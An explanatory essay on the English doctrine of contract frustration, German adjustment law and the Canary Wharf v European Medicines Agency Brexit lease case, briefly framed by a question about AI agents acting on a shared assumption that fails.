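# Brexit and COVID-19 frustration cases: when one event upsets many contracts at once, and what that suggests for AI agents

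## How contract law treats a failed assumption, and earlier events that upset many contracts at once (1902–2016)

Frustration is the rule of English contract law that automatically ends a contract when a later event, which neither party caused, makes performance radically different from what the parties promised. Judges developed the rule in cases about single mishaps, such as a fire in a music hall. Britain's exit from the European Union (Brexit) and the closure of shops and restaurants during the COVID-19 pandemic each made the same assumption false in thousands of agreements at once, but the courts still considered each agreement separately. Should it matter to one tenant's case that thousands of other tenants are in the same position? The problem now also arises with AI agents (AI systems that buy, book or take other actions on someone's behalf), many of which may act on a single assumption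 that suddenly fails.

Premise failure here means that an assumption behind a contract or an instruction turns out to be false or becomes false. A mass premise failure occurs when one event does this to many contracts or instructions at once. Neither has any legal effect of its own. The legal outcome depends on risk allocation, the division of losses between the parties by the contract's terms or by general rules. Schmidt (2022), in *Risikotragung bei Großkatastrophen*, a German article on who bears the loss in large disasters, points out that bearing a risk is never merely a fact. When a building burns down, the owner loses the building, but the law decides whether the owner or somebody else bears the financial loss.

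### The English test

English courts began with a much harsher rule. In *Paradine v Jane* (1647), the court made a tenant pay three years' rent even though an invading army had kept him off the land, because he had promised the rent without conditions. More than two centuries later, in *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), Mr Justice Blackburn read a condition into such a promise and excused the owner of a music hall that had burned down before the hirers could use it.

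The test that judges apply today comes from *Davis Contractors Ltd v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In July 1946 Davis, a building firm, agreed to build 78 houses for the council within eight months for about £92,000. Skilled labour was short throughout the industry, and the work took 22 months. It cost the firm £115,233, and the council paid £94,424. An arbitrator found that both sides had expected there to be enough workers, and concluded that the contract had lost its basis. The Lords disagreed. Lord Radcliffe wrote that frustration occurs when, without default by either side, changed circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different from that which was undertaken by the contract", so that a party could say "It was not this that I promised to do." Davis's work had been slower and more expensive than expected,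 but it was still the work the firm had promised. Hardship, inconvenience and financial loss are not enough to frustrate a contract.

The firm had written its assumption down in a covering letter, which made its tender subject to adequate supplies of labour and materials. But the formal contract listed the documents that formed part of it, and the letter was not among them. The assumption therefore did not help the firm, even though both sides had held it.

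Lord Simon restated the test in the House of Lords in *National Carriers Ltd v Panalpina (Northern) Ltd* (1980) and spelled out two further conditions. The contract must not sufficiently provide for the event. The event must also change the nature of the outstanding rights and duties, "not merely the expense or onerousness", so far beyond what the parties could reasonably have contemplated that it would be unjust to hold them to the contract's literal words.

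Lord Justice Bingham listed five settled points about frustration in the Court of Appeal's *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V.* (1990), which lawyers call *The Super Servant Two* after a lost barge. Frustration exists to prevent the injustice that literal enforcement would cause after a significant change in circumstances. Because it ends the contract and frees both sides, courts must keep it within very narrow limits. It takes effect at once, whether or not either party does anything. The event must not come from the act or choice of the party relying on it, and that party must not be to blame for it.

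In that case Wijsmuller, a specialist carrier, had agreed to move a drilling rig from Japan to the North Sea on either of two large semi-submersible barges, whichever it preferred. One barge sank in the Zaire River in January 1981, months before the voyage, and Wijsmuller had committed the other to different cargoes for the same period. The court held that the rig contract was not frustrated, because Wijsmuller had itself chosen to keep the surviving barge for other customers. A clause in the contract let Wijsmuller cancel for perils of the sea, but not if its own negligence had sunk the barge. The rule on choice is severe when one event upsets many contracts. A supplier that can still serve only some of its customers has to choose among them, and every customer left out can cite that choice to argue that its contract was not frustrated.

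Earlier judges asked, roughly, what the parties would have agreed had they thought of the event beforehand, and spoke of an implied term. Lord Radcliffe objected that nobody can answer that question, and Lord Hailsham said in 1980 that he had "not the least idea" what the parties before him would have said. Judges now compare the bargain directly with the new circumstances. In the leading Brexit case, the High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), Mr Justice Marcus Smith took his method from a 2007 judgment by Lord Justice Rix. Rix had listed what a court should weigh: the terms, their context, what both sides knew and expected (above all about risk), the nature of the event, and what performance still looks possible. He added that a judge must measure the outcome against the demands of justice, but agreed that this does not let a court release a party just because a change has hurt it.

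### Discharge and adjustment

Frustration discharges the contract, so it ends and neither side owes further performance. Under the doctrine, an English court cannot adjust the contract so that it continues on changed terms, such as a higher price or a lower rent. Lord Loreburn said in a wartime shipping case of 1916 that "No court has an absolving power", and the judges have not claimed a power to rewrite contracts either.

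The builder in Davis wanted more money and had no wish to leave the site. Lord Reid explained in the House of Lords that if the contract still applied, the firm could claim nothing beyond what it had received. If the contract had ended, the council admitted owing almost all of the £17,651 that the arbitrator had first allowed for unavoidable extra cost. The firm was therefore in the awkward position of arguing that its contract had ended partway through the work, even though it had finished all 78 houses. Lord Reid could find no moment at which the contract had ended.

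Rix illustrated the same point with time charters, under which a ship is hired for a period and the hirer carries the risk of delay. If a delay becomes long enough to frustrate the charter, all of that risk passes to the owner. The doctrine does not split the loss between the parties, which is a large part of why judges keep it narrow. Frustration moves a loss from the party the contract had placed it on to the other, who may have done nothing to deserve it and may have set the price on the assumption that the first party would bear it.

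### Why leases are hard to frustrate

Until 1980 English lawyers could not be sure that frustration applied to leases. *Frustrated Leases* (Robertson, 1982) sets out the two old arguments against it. The first is that a lease is more than a contract, because it transfers an interest in land for a term of years. Once the tenant has that interest, the landlord has delivered what the tenant bargained for, and no later event can make delivery impossible. The second is that a tenant is like a house buyer and carries the risk of what happens to the property during the term. When the House of Lords considered the question in 1945, two judges thought frustration could apply to leases, two thought it could not, and the fifth gave no view. Viscount Simon, who thought it could, gave the extreme example of a case where "some vast convulsion swallowed up the property altogether".

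The *Panalpina* case settled the question of principle. Panalpina had rented a warehouse in Kingston Street, Hull, for ten years from January 1974, and the lease allowed no other use without the landlord's consent. A derelict Victorian warehouse, legally protected as a historic building, stood opposite. In May 1979 the city council closed the street to vehicles because the derelict building had become dangerous, and lorries could no longer reach Panalpina's loading bay. Demolition required official consent and a public inquiry, so the closure was likely to last about 20 months. Panalpina stopped paying, and the landlord sued for two quarters' rent, £5,115.

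In *National Carriers Ltd v Panalpina (Northern) Ltd*, the House of Lords held that a lease can be frustrated. Lord Wilberforce did not think it enough that a tenant still has his interest in the land if he can neither use it nor sell it. Lord Simon said that Panalpina had bargained for the use of a warehouse, not for a term of years in the abstract. In reply to the fear that tenants would flood the courts with bad excuses for not paying, Lords Hailsham and Roskill said the defence would rarely succeed. Panalpina still had to pay, because the interruption was temporary and about three years of the ten-year lease would remain once the barriers came down.

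Panalpina's problem was use risk, the risk that rented premises cannot serve, or cannot profitably serve, the purpose for which the tenant took them. English law ordinarily leaves that risk with the tenant, and a long lease strengthens this position. A closure of some months would defeat the purpose of a short hiring but takes up only a small part of a ten-year lease. Anyone who signs a lease for decades also knows that the world will change during it, and the judge in the Brexit case read a 25-year term with no break clause as acceptance of that risk.

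Most commercial tenants can also pass the premises on, by assigning the lease (transferring it outright) or by subletting. An early wartime case shows how much weight courts give this right. Before the First World War, an Austrian took a three-year lease of a flat at Westcliff-on-Sea. When war broke out, a government order barred enemy aliens from living in certain areas, including Westcliff. The order affected every enemy national who rented a home there, yet in *London and Northern Estates Company v Schlesinger* (1916) the court held that the tenant had to keep paying. He could still lend the flat to friends, or sublet it with the landlord's consent, which the landlord could not unreasonably withhold. Marcus Smith, in the High Court, concluded from this that a legal ban frustrates a contract only if it removes all or substantially all of the benefit one party gets from it. A tenant who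 can sublet seldom loses that much. *Schlesinger* did not raise the harder question of whether the right is worth anything when the same event leaves no one to sublet to, since British tenants could still rent at Westcliff.

### The coronation cases

In English law, the first famous failure of an assumption behind many contracts at once involved rooms and boats, mostly let for a day or two. Processions through London for the coronation of Edward VII were planned for 26 and 27 June 1902, and people with a good view of the route had let rooms and seats at high prices. The King fell seriously ill, and the processions did not take place on those days. Schmidt, relying on the contract scholar Guenter Treitel, notes that the organisers postponed and reduced the processions rather than simply cancelling them. Schmidt adds that the contracts and the parties' behaviour varied so much that it is misleading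 to speak of "the" coronation case.

The best-known coronation case is the Court of Appeal's *Krell v. Henry* (1903). Henry saw a notice in the windows of Paul Krell's flat at 56A Pall Mall, offering windows for viewing the processions. After the housekeeper told him how good the view was, he took the rooms for the two days, but not the nights, for £75 and paid £25 in advance. The two letters that made up the contract did not mention the coronation. When Henry refused to pay the other £50, Krell sued and lost.

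Lord Justice Vaughan Williams asked what the foundation of the contract was in all the circumstances, whether the event prevented performance of the contract, and whether the event was of a kind the parties could not reasonably have had in contemplation when they made the contract. He held that the foundation, for the owner as much as for the hirer, was the procession as seen from those particular rooms. Henry could still have sat at the window and watched ordinary traffic, so this was frustration of purpose, in which performance remains possible but the purpose both parties shared has gone. The judges relied on the notice and on what the housekeeper said to establish that purpose. They used these surrounding facts more generously than the court in Davis used the builder's letter half a century later.

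*Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* arose from the same illness but had the opposite result. Hutton had hired a steamboat to take paying passengers to see the royal review of the fleet at Spithead, off the south coast, and then on a cruise round the ships. The review was cancelled, but the fleet was still there. Hutton refused to pay the balance of the hire, and the Court of Appeal ruled that he owed it.

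Vaughan Williams sat in both cases and used the same example in each to explain the difference. A man who hires a cab to Epsom on Derby Day at a high price must still pay if the race does not take place. He hired the cab to see the race, but any other cab would have done as well, and the driver had nothing to do with his reason for going. The boat was like the cab. Hutton had his own reasons for hiring it, to see the review and to carry passengers at his own commercial risk, whereas Krell had sold a view of a procession.

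Marcus Smith later offered a way to check which side of the line a contract falls on, which is to ask whether the buyer would still have a complaint if the price dropped to fit the new conditions. Hutton would not, since he could still take a boat trip round the fleet at an ordinary rate, whereas Henry would have had no use for the rooms even at a large discount. The answer depends, though, on what one takes the seller to have sold. Marcus Smith accepted that matters would have been very different for a hotel room let at a higher rate because of the crowds, although its guest might have wanted exactly the view that Henry wanted. The result in *Krell* therefore depended heavily on how Krell had advertised the rooms. Nobody has built much on *Krell* in disputes over shops and offices, because Vaughan Williams stressed that Henry had no lease, only a licence to use rooms "for a particular purpose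 and none other", and a landlord who lets a shop for fifteen years has rarely sold the tenant a stream of customers.

Henry did not recover his £25. Schmidt explains that he had dropped that claim because the same court had recently rejected a similar one in another coronation dispute. The Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943 now allows a court to order the return of money paid before the frustrating event, less an allowance for the other side's expenses.

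No one in these cases won by pointing to how many contracts were affected. The illness had upset contracts all along the route, but Vaughan Williams still wrote, "Each case must be judged by its own circumstances."

### War, inflation and the German basis of the contract

German lawyers encountered the problem of windows rented to watch a coronation procession that never took place before English lawyers did. Such a procession failed to take place in Prussia in 1840, and the jurist Rudolf von Jhering included the problem in a collection of unsolved cases in 1847. According to Schmidt, German writers have always agreed that the person who rented the window does not have to pay. They disagree about the legal grounds. Some treat the landlord's performance as impossible, others see a defect in the rented thing, and a third group relies on the *Geschäftsgrundlage* (the basis of the contract),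 meaning the shared assumptions on which the parties based their agreement.

German courts adopted that last idea in response to a far larger catastrophe, the inflation during and after the First World War. Prices rose so fast that a seller who had fixed a price in marks might receive almost nothing in real terms by the date of delivery, and the Civil Code of 1900 contained no general rule about changed circumstances. The jurist Paul Oertmann published a book on the basis of the contract in 1921. In February 1922 the Reichsgericht, then the highest German civil court, adopted his concept in a dispute over the sale of a spinning mill, where the fall of the mark had eroded the agreed price. In November 1923, when one US dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks, the court refused to let a borrower pay off a pre-war mortgage at face value in paper money, holding that good faith required the debt to be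 revalued.

By establishing that debts could be adjusted, the judges had taken on an enormous number of adjustments, one lawsuit at a time. In 1925 parliament replaced much of that work with fixed rates, usually a quarter of the original gold value for mortgages.

The doctrine itself remained judge-made until a reform of the law of obligations wrote it into section 313 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2002. A party can demand adjustment of the contract if three things are true:

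1. Circumstances that became the basis of the contract have changed seriously since the parties made it.
2. The parties would not have made the contract, or would have made it on different terms, had they foreseen the change.
3. Taking account of all the circumstances, and in particular of how the contract or the law divides the risk, one party cannot reasonably be expected to keep to the unchanged terms.

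Section 313 reverses the English order of remedies. Adjustment comes first, and the disadvantaged party may withdraw, or give notice in a continuing contract such as a lease, only if adjustment is impossible or unreasonable for one side. The section also covers assumptions that were false from the start, which English lawyers handle under the separate law of mistake. Its second element is the question that Lord Radcliffe and Lord Hailsham thought nobody could answer. German courts answer it fairly easily, since almost anyone who had foreseen a disaster would have bargained differently. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the third element. A German tenant, like an English one, ordinarily bears the use risk and cannot claim a lower rent merely because business is bad.

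German lawyers make a further distinction that has no counterpart in English law. The basis of a contract usually consists of particular facts that both parties took for granted, such as a procession passing a window. The *große Geschäftsgrundlage*, or wider basis, is the expectation that war, hyperinflation or catastrophe will not shake the general political, economic and social order. The model case is the hyperinflation of the 1920s, and courts returned to the idea after 1945 and after the collapse of East Germany. An event on that scale is not part of either side's ordinary business risk, which gives a judge a reason to look beyond the two parties. In a 1953 report to the German Jurists' Conference, Gerhard Kegel complained that the Code's ordinary rules could not deal fairly with such upheavals because they put accidental losses wholly on one party. The wider basis does not imply that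 the parties should split the loss equally, and in the pandemic the German courts had to decide how far it would help the tenant of a closed shop.

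## Brexit and one lease: Canary Wharf v European Medicines Agency (2017–2026)

The leading Brexit case concerned a single office lease. The tenant was the European Medicines Agency, the EU body that coordinates the evaluation and supervision of medicines across the member states. The member states' governments had put its seat in London in 1993, and the agency had no power to move it. Its landlords were companies in the Canary Wharf group, which runs the Canary Wharf office district in east London.

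The building at 25–30 Churchill Place did not exist when the two sides began to negotiate. Mr Justice Marcus Smith found in the High Court that Canary Wharf would not have built it without a large tenant committed in advance. Under agreements signed on 5 August 2011, Canary Wharf had to finish the building and the agency had to take a lease in an agreed form. The lease followed on 21 October 2014 and runs for 25 years, to 30 June 2039. It has no break clause, which would let the tenant leave early by giving notice. The agency had asked for one, but Canary Wharf refused.

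Canary Wharf gave the European Medicines Agency an inducement of more than £40 million in return for the long commitment. The agency's *Annual accounts* (2026) still list a cash contribution equal to 37 months' rent. The agency had also told the EU institutions that control its budget about the terms. They asked about the lease's length and its lack of a break clause, and the European Parliament gave a favourable opinion in June 2011.

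Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016 and gave formal notice on 29 March 2017. On 2 August 2017 the agency wrote to Canary Wharf that "if and when Brexit occurs" it would treat the lease as frustrated. The member states chose Amsterdam as the agency's new home that November, and an EU regulation of 14 November 2018 fixed its seat there from 30 March 2019, the day after Britain was due to leave.

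The letter put about £500 million of future payments in doubt. According to Estates Gazette's *EMA ends legal dispute with Canary Wharf Group after WeWork sublet*, the landlord needed the rent to repay the loans behind the building, and it went to court in July 2018 out of concern for its shareholders and lenders. It asked the court to declare, before Brexit happened, that neither Britain's withdrawal nor the agency's move would frustrate the lease.

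### Starting from the harshest Brexit

Marcus Smith heard the case over nine days in January 2019, when nobody knew on what terms Britain would leave. He listed five possibilities: Britain might leave with no agreement on 29 March, leave with no agreement later, ratify the Withdrawal Agreement the government had negotiated in 2018, negotiate a different one, or cancel its notice and stay. He would have preferred to wait, but the parties wanted an answer before exit day, and another judge had ordered a fast trial for that reason.

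The judge first assumed that Britain would leave on 29 March without an agreement, though he said this was not a forecast. Nothing would then soften the effect on the agency, so a lease that survived a no-deal exit would very probably survive a milder one. If he had decided that a no-deal exit would frustrate the lease, he would have had to consider separately whether the Withdrawal Agreement would too, since it kept EU law in force in Britain for a transition period and preserved the agency's London arrangements until it had finished moving. He considered that agreement anyway and found that the lease would also survive under it.

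He refused to consider an agreement that nobody had yet written, since that would have been guesswork. After several postponements, Britain left on 31 January 2020 under such an agreement, with renegotiated terms. His answer fit those terms only because he had reasoned from the worst case.

### The argument from illegality

The agency relied mainly on illegality. English law may treat a contract as frustrated when a later change in the law, or in the parties' circumstances, makes performance unlawful. The agency argued that Britain would be a "third country" (a non-member of the EU) after Brexit, and that an EU agency could not lawfully have its seat in one. It also said it could not lawfully sublet the offices there or assign the lease, because acting as a commercial landlord was not one of its functions. It concluded that paying rent for a building it could not use would be *ultra vires*,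 or beyond its legal powers.

The agency's argument needed that many steps because the Austrian tenant at Westcliff had lost in 1916 on the ground that he could still sublet his flat. The agency therefore had to rule out every possible use of the offices. This was a little awkward, because since late 2017 its property advisers had been looking for someone to take over the space from a date after Brexit. Canary Wharf's lawyers said that this contradicted the frustration argument. The judge did not hold it against the agency, since the two sides had been trying to solve the problem without a lawsuit.

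Marcus Smith looked first at the agency's powers. The regulation that governs the agency gives it the widest legal capacity "in all Member States", including capacity to dispose of land and to take part in lawsuits. The agency read those words as a limit, leaving it no such capacity elsewhere. He found this far-fetched, because on that reading the agency could not even sue a supplier outside the EU in the supplier's own courts. The EU's Court of Justice had already held, after the European Commission sued American cigarette manufacturers in New York, that nearly identical words in the treaties expressed a general principle that was not confined to the member states. The agency's reading also led to an odd result under the lease. If moving out took away the power to sublet, the agency would lose that power even when it moved out by choice, making the subletting terms it had signed useless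 to it.

He also found no rule that an EU agency must have its seat inside the EU. Every agency did, but for good practical and political reasons, and a practice among states becomes binding international law only if they follow it because they believe the law requires it. The United Nations had run an office in Geneva for 56 years before Switzerland became a member. The Withdrawal Agreement was also written on the assumption that EU agencies could go on operating in Britain for a time after exit. So the agency could lawfully have stayed, although the EU had good reason to move it, and it could certainly sublet, assign and pay rent.

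That disposed of the argument, but the judge also considered what would follow if he had misread EU law. He concluded that the result would be the same under English law. The law of a body's home jurisdiction determines whether it has the power to make a contract, but the law governing the contract, here English law, determines whether a later event ends it. English courts do make exceptions, notably where performance becomes illegal in the country where it must take place, but nobody suggested that paying the rent would be illegal in London.

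Until exit day, EU law was part of English law by Act of Parliament. So on the agency's own case, Brexit would take away its powers and at the same moment turn the rules that took them away into foreign law, which the English doctrine of frustration disregards.

This is the most debatable step in the judgment. Marcus Smith called the idea of an incapacity that arises after the contract "novel", and neither precedent he relied on involved one. In the first, some Norwegian local authorities had lacked the power to make their contracts from the start. The second was Lord Sumption's statement, in a case about a failed bank, that English courts normally disregard foreign measures that change debts governed by English law. Together, they mean that a contract is void under English law if a foreign public body has no power to make it on the day it signs, but the body remains bound if it loses that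 power the next day.

The case that the judge thought closest on its facts, *R v. Reilly* (1934), reached the opposite result. The Privy Council held that a Canadian statute abolishing a public board discharged a board member's contract, but that statute belonged to the same legal system as the contract. There is also a good reason to treat incapacity at signing differently from later incapacity. A landlord can check a tenant's powers before signing, but not what a foreign legislature will do over the next 25 years. Canary Wharf had a legal opinion from the law firm Allen & Overy that the agency could enter into the lease and perform it. If later incapacity counted, a government could free its own agencies from English contracts by rewriting their powers.

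### What would have frustrated the lease

The judge also considered what would follow if he was wrong on both points, so that EU law did forbid the agency to use or dispose of the offices and English law took that into account. He said the lease would then be frustrated, subject to the question of self-induced frustration. The agency's ability to pay the rent lawfully would not change this, because it would have lost every way of enjoying the premises.

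The passage shows that a 25-year lease with no break clause can be frustrated even if the building is undamaged and other people could work in it. It is slightly at odds with Marcus Smith's later statement in the judgment that an agency unable to assign or sublet under the terms of the lease would have to keep the offices and go on paying. The two statements fit together if the lease put the risk of finding no taker on the agency but was based on the assumption that the agency would be legally free to look for one. On that reading, a tenant who may sublet but finds nobody bears the loss, while a tenant whom the law forbids to sublet at all may escape it, largely regardless of how badly either is hurt.

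### Self-induced frustration

Marcus Smith held that the agency would have lost even then, because any frustration would have been self-induced. *The Super Servant Two* had already shown how strictly English law treats a party's own choices, and he also cited *Maritime National Fish Ltd v. Ocean Trawlers Ltd*, a 1935 Privy Council case. The company in that case operated five trawlers but could get licences for only three. It chose to leave a hired trawler unlicensed, so it could not rely on the missing licence to escape the hire contract. Self-induced frustration does not require blame. The court considers everything the party could have done about the event, before or after it happened, and asks whether the outcome was within its control.

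The agency had chosen neither Brexit nor the move to Amsterdam. But the EU had written the 2018 regulation and could have used it to let the agency wind down its London lease in an orderly way. The Withdrawal Agreement contained provisions of roughly that kind. The agency replied that it was a separate legal person and could not answer for what the EU as a whole had failed to do. The judge thought that the agency could not rely on the regulation as the thing that forced it out of London and also say that the regulation's contents were irrelevant. He therefore looked at the agency "in its constitutional context within the European Union".

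Treating the EU's omissions as the agency's own is a large step, since the EU was not the tenant and the agency could not legislate. Whether it is convincing depends on the source of the supposed bar. If the agency could not sublet because its founding regulation did not grant the power, the EU's legislature could have added it in a sentence. But if the treaties themselves barred an agency from having its seat outside the EU, no regulation could have changed that, and it is hard to see what the agency or the legislature should have done. The finding is therefore more convincing on subletting than on the seat. Subletting also matters more, since the power to sublet would have been enough to keep the lease from being frustrated.

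The judge took a similar view of the agency's complaint about paying twice. Rent and service charges in London had cost the agency €17.7 million in 2017, about 14% of its staff budget, and it expected running costs of about €13.6 million in Amsterdam in 2020. He accepted that the hardship was real and unexpected. But the EU had examined and approved the London costs in 2011. Amsterdam was the new commitment, and as far as he could see, the EU had taken it on without working out how to pay for it.

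### The refusal to ask the EU court

The agency wanted the Court of Justice to rule on the extent of its powers. A trial judge may refer a question of EU law to that court if he needs the answer to decide the case, and English courts had said that a judge with any real doubt should normally do so. The agency argued that Marcus Smith had to refer the question. National courts may not declare an EU act invalid, and the agency compared this to holding it to its lease, which it said would in effect order an EU body to act unlawfully. He found the comparison tenuous because he was not declaring anything invalid.

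He also declined to use his discretion to refer the EU law points to the EU court. He called the dispute a "one-off case" that raised no question of general importance, and said the immense significance of Brexit did not make every legal question arising from it significant. The EU law points were steps towards a larger question of English law, which the EU court could not answer. They were also not critical to his decision, because he would test the outcome on the assumption that the agency was right about its powers. He gave no weight to delay, though the EU court could hardly have replied by 29 March.

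The weak point is the claim that EU law was not critical. On the judge's own reasoning, if the agency was right about its powers, the lease would have been frustrated but for two further holdings. He held that English law ignores a foreign incapacity that arises after the contract is made, and that the agency was answerable for what the EU had failed to do. Both holdings applied the law in a new way. Had an appeal court rejected them, the outcome would have depended on the questions he had not referred, and he acknowledged that in that case somebody would have to consider the agency's powers "extremely carefully".

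The description "one-off" is also open to doubt, because the European Banking Authority had its seat in London too, moved to Paris in 2019, and was dealt with in the same article of the Withdrawal Agreement as the medicines agency. However, the judge said he was completely confident about the agency's powers, and the New York litigation gave him good grounds for that. The Court of Justice would more likely than not have agreed with him. A reference to that court would still have protected the judgment against a small doubt about its foundations.

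### The argument from common purpose

The agency's other argument was frustration of purpose, which the judge called frustration of common purpose. The agency said that both sides had meant the building to be its headquarters for 25 years and that Brexit had destroyed that purpose.

A court assesses what the parties expected when they committed themselves, in this case on 5 August 2011. To help the judge avoid hindsight, two political scientists, Tim Bale for the agency and Will Jennings for the landlord, had collected what people were saying at that time about Britain leaving the EU. The EU treaties already allowed a member state to leave, and some politicians were calling for Britain to do so, but the main debate was about the terms of its membership. A witness from DLA Piper, the agency's law firm, said that its property lawyers had first considered Brexit in 2016. Marcus Smith concluded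 that Brexit had been foreseeable as a theoretical possibility but not "relevantly foreseeable", meaning that he could infer nothing from the parties' failure to mention it.

This helped the agency, but the lease set out in detail what would happen if it left. The agency could sublet all or part of the building or assign the lease to a new tenant. Canary Wharf could demand a guarantor for most subtenants, and it could refuse a new tenant whose finances were too weak or who had sovereign immunity. If the new tenant was not an EU body, Canary Wharf could make the agency guarantee the rent. These terms protected the landlord's income whoever occupied the offices and whatever the agency's reason for leaving.

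The judge also looked at the negotiations and found that the two sides had wanted different things. The agency wanted offices made to its own design, a flexible term and a low rent. Canary Wharf wanted a steady long-term income at a high rent. It agreed to a conference centre with "UN-style" seating and a second entrance for the agency's own use, but the judge thought it would have been far less accommodating if any of the agency's requests had made the building harder to let to others. The two sides had also argued over the agency's legal immunities, such as the protection of its premises from search and seizure. Canary Wharf's solicitors tried to keep references to these immunities out of the lease, and gave in only when the agency refused to sign without them.

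The agency had cited these immunities as proof of a shared purpose, but the judge took the argument over them as evidence that there was none. He accepted that Brexit would weaken the immunities, because the British Parliament would be able to change them, but held that this did not make the lease radically different. Unlike the rooms in *Krell v. Henry*, the offices had no shared purpose beyond the terms of the contract. In hindsight, the agency had paid too much for a lease without enough flexibility.

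### "Brexit" or "the tenant has to leave"

The court found that nobody could have been expected to plan for Brexit, but also that the lease covered what happened. Much of its reasoning depends on paragraph 212, a short passage between these two findings. There Marcus Smith warned against tying foreseeability too closely to the exact event that occurred, because an event can usually be described in several ways. The agency described this one as the United Kingdom's withdrawal from the EU, but he wrote that it could equally be described as the agency's involuntary need to leave its offices because of circumstances beyond its control.

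How the event is described almost decides the case. Brexit was not relevantly foreseeable in 2011, and no term of the lease mentions it. But anyone could foresee that something might force the tenant out over 25 years, and the lease has pages on what happens when the tenant leaves. Later in the judgment Marcus Smith still called the supervening event the withdrawal of the United Kingdom, but by the end he had found that it was "in reality the EMA's involuntary departure from the Premises". After that, there was little left to decide, because an event that the parties have provided for does not frustrate their contract.

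The danger in this is that a court free to choose how it describes an event can choose the result, because any event can be described broadly enough to sound ordinary. The King's illness in 1902, for example, becomes "the hirer no longer has a use for the rooms". That happens all the time to people who hire rooms, and on that description Henry should have paid.

Marcus Smith took his description of the event from the lease, whose subletting and assignment terms cover a tenant's departure whatever its cause. To accept the agency's case, he would have had to add a distinction under which the agency bore the loss if the EU moved it to please a new member state, but not if the EU moved it because of Brexit. Nothing in the lease or the negotiations suggested that either side had meant this. The decision in *Krell* is consistent with this approach, because the two letters that made up that contract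 contained nothing about what would happen if Henry had no use for the rooms.

This method is respectable, and it suits a lease that the parties had bargained over so closely. But nearly every commercial lease contains terms on subletting and assignment, many of them standard wording that nobody thought about for long. If such terms always count as provision for a tenant who has to leave, whatever the cause, then loss of use will frustrate a commercial lease only in the rare case where the law bars every use, including subletting.

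The agency would probably have lost even if the judge had kept to its own description. An unforeseen event still has to make performance radically different, and the agency would have been left with a sound office building that it could lawfully sublet in a city full of possible tenants. It would also have had to show a purpose that both sides shared. But the argument would have been much closer, and the judge would have had to weigh the justice of the two outcomes seriously. Instead, he dealt with relative justice briefly and said that the allocation of risk in the lease coloured his view of it. Discharge would have cost Canary Wharf the income on which it had financed the building, and the agency could have paid more for a shorter lease.

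How an event is described also determines how much its scale can matter. Described as Brexit, the event affected thousands of other businesses and public bodies as well as the agency. The judge instead described it as a tenant having to leave, which happens to some tenant every week. He therefore treated one instance of a mass premise failure as an ordinary private misfortune, for which ordinary contract terms were good enough. He accepted that Brexit was a "seismic event", but its size did not affect the result.

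### The settlement, and what one test case could settle

The agency appealed but withdrew the appeal when it settled with its landlord on 2 July 2019, so the High Court's decision stands. According to the European Medicines Agency's *EMA confirms WeWork as new sub-tenant for 30 Churchill Place*, it sublet all 26,450 square metres to WeWork, a shared-office company, until the lease ends in June 2039.

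Matthew Baker, a property litigator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons (2019), thought the settlement most likely reflected a possible lack of merit in the appeal. He may be right, but the settlement is poor evidence of that. The agency had found a subtenant for the whole building and the whole term, so it had little left to gain from winning, and settling spared both sides the risk of losing.

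The judgment was a strong warning to others who hoped to escape contracts because of Brexit. Few tenants could have had a better argument than an EU body that EU legislation had ordered out of the country. A bank that moved its traders to Frankfurt to make business easier had a much weaker argument. After February 2019, any tenant in Britain who hoped to escape a lease because of Brexit had to explain why a term allowing it to sublet did not cover the case. The judgment also made clear that higher costs, weaker legal protection or a sensible wish to be inside the EU would not be enough to end a lease.

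The declaration bound only the agency and its landlord. Other High Court judges would normally follow the reasoning but did not have to, and the Court of Appeal was free to reject it. No higher court considered the points that most needed its attention, on later incapacity and on the EU's responsibility for the agency's position. The parties to a test case can settle it when that suits them, even if many others are waiting for the answer.

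The judgment also depended heavily on the particular lease. Without its terms on what happens if one side has to withdraw, Marcus Smith would have had no basis for his broad description. The question of a shared purpose would have arisen much more sharply if the contract had been entirely about access to the EU market from a British base. He also suggested that if parties signed after the referendum without a Brexit clause, a court might treat the omission as relevant to who bears the risk. The same event could therefore be unforeseeable in a contract of 2011 and an accepted risk in one of 2017. A single answer for all the contracts that Brexit had upset would have required legislation.

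### Who has paid the rent

The judgment left the use risk with the agency, and for four years the sublease covered most of it. In November 2023 WeWork's parent company filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States and began renegotiating its leases elsewhere as well. *EU faces potential €450mn post-Brexit bill on empty London offices*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that WeWork stopped paying rent on Churchill Place on 1 January 2024 but kept paying service charges. WeWork said it was up to date with its obligations.

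The €450 million in that headline is a worst case. The agency had told members of the European Parliament that it would need about €30 million a year for rent, taxes and running costs until it found a new occupant, and the report multiplied this by the 15 years left on the lease. The agency thought a new letting would take at least two years, with more than 15% of the office space in Canary Wharf standing empty. Its building now counted as second-hand and would fetch £29 to £35 per square foot, against £50 to £57 for newer space. The agency would also have to offer rent-free periods worth about a quarter of the rent.

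This helps show how much a right to sublet is worth when few tenants want the space, a question the Westcliff case had left open. In 2024 the agency's right was worth far less than the rent it owed. The agency bore the loss because the judge had treated that right as the parties' chosen way of dealing with an involuntary departure.

The agency asked for a political solution and hinted that British officials might move into the building. The European Commission answered that the Brexit agreements did not cover the matter and that it was not responsible for the contract. British officials had visited the offices but shown no interest in them. Taylor (2024) reported in *Euro Roundup* that a committee of the European Parliament had also called for a long-term political resolution, because the lease was drawing resources away from the agency's work on public health.

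The immediate crisis ended with a private agreement of a kind that an English court could not have imposed. On 10 October 2024 the agency, with its landlord's consent, agreed to accept a lower rent from its subtenant, WeWork, part of which depends on WeWork's turnover in the building. WeWork still pays the service charges and the landlord's insurance in full, and the agency's own rent to Canary Wharf did not change.

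The European Medicines Agency reports that in 2025 it paid Canary Wharf €17.4 million in rent and received €3.4 million in rent from WeWork. At the end of that year it had set aside €107.9 million for the expected shortfall up to 2039. That is far below €450 million, mainly because the agency assumes that WeWork will stay and keep paying, and discounts future payments to their present value.

The EU budget covers most of the gap. In 2019 the judge doubted that the agency would have to pay a second rent from its existing budget, and so far he has been largely right. *Brexit keeps costing (a lot)* (Bonini, 2026) reports figures that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, gave the European Parliament. The EU added €11.2 million to the agency's funding for this purpose in 2024, €13.3 million in 2025 and €13 million in 2026, and the Commission planned a further €12.3 million for 2027.

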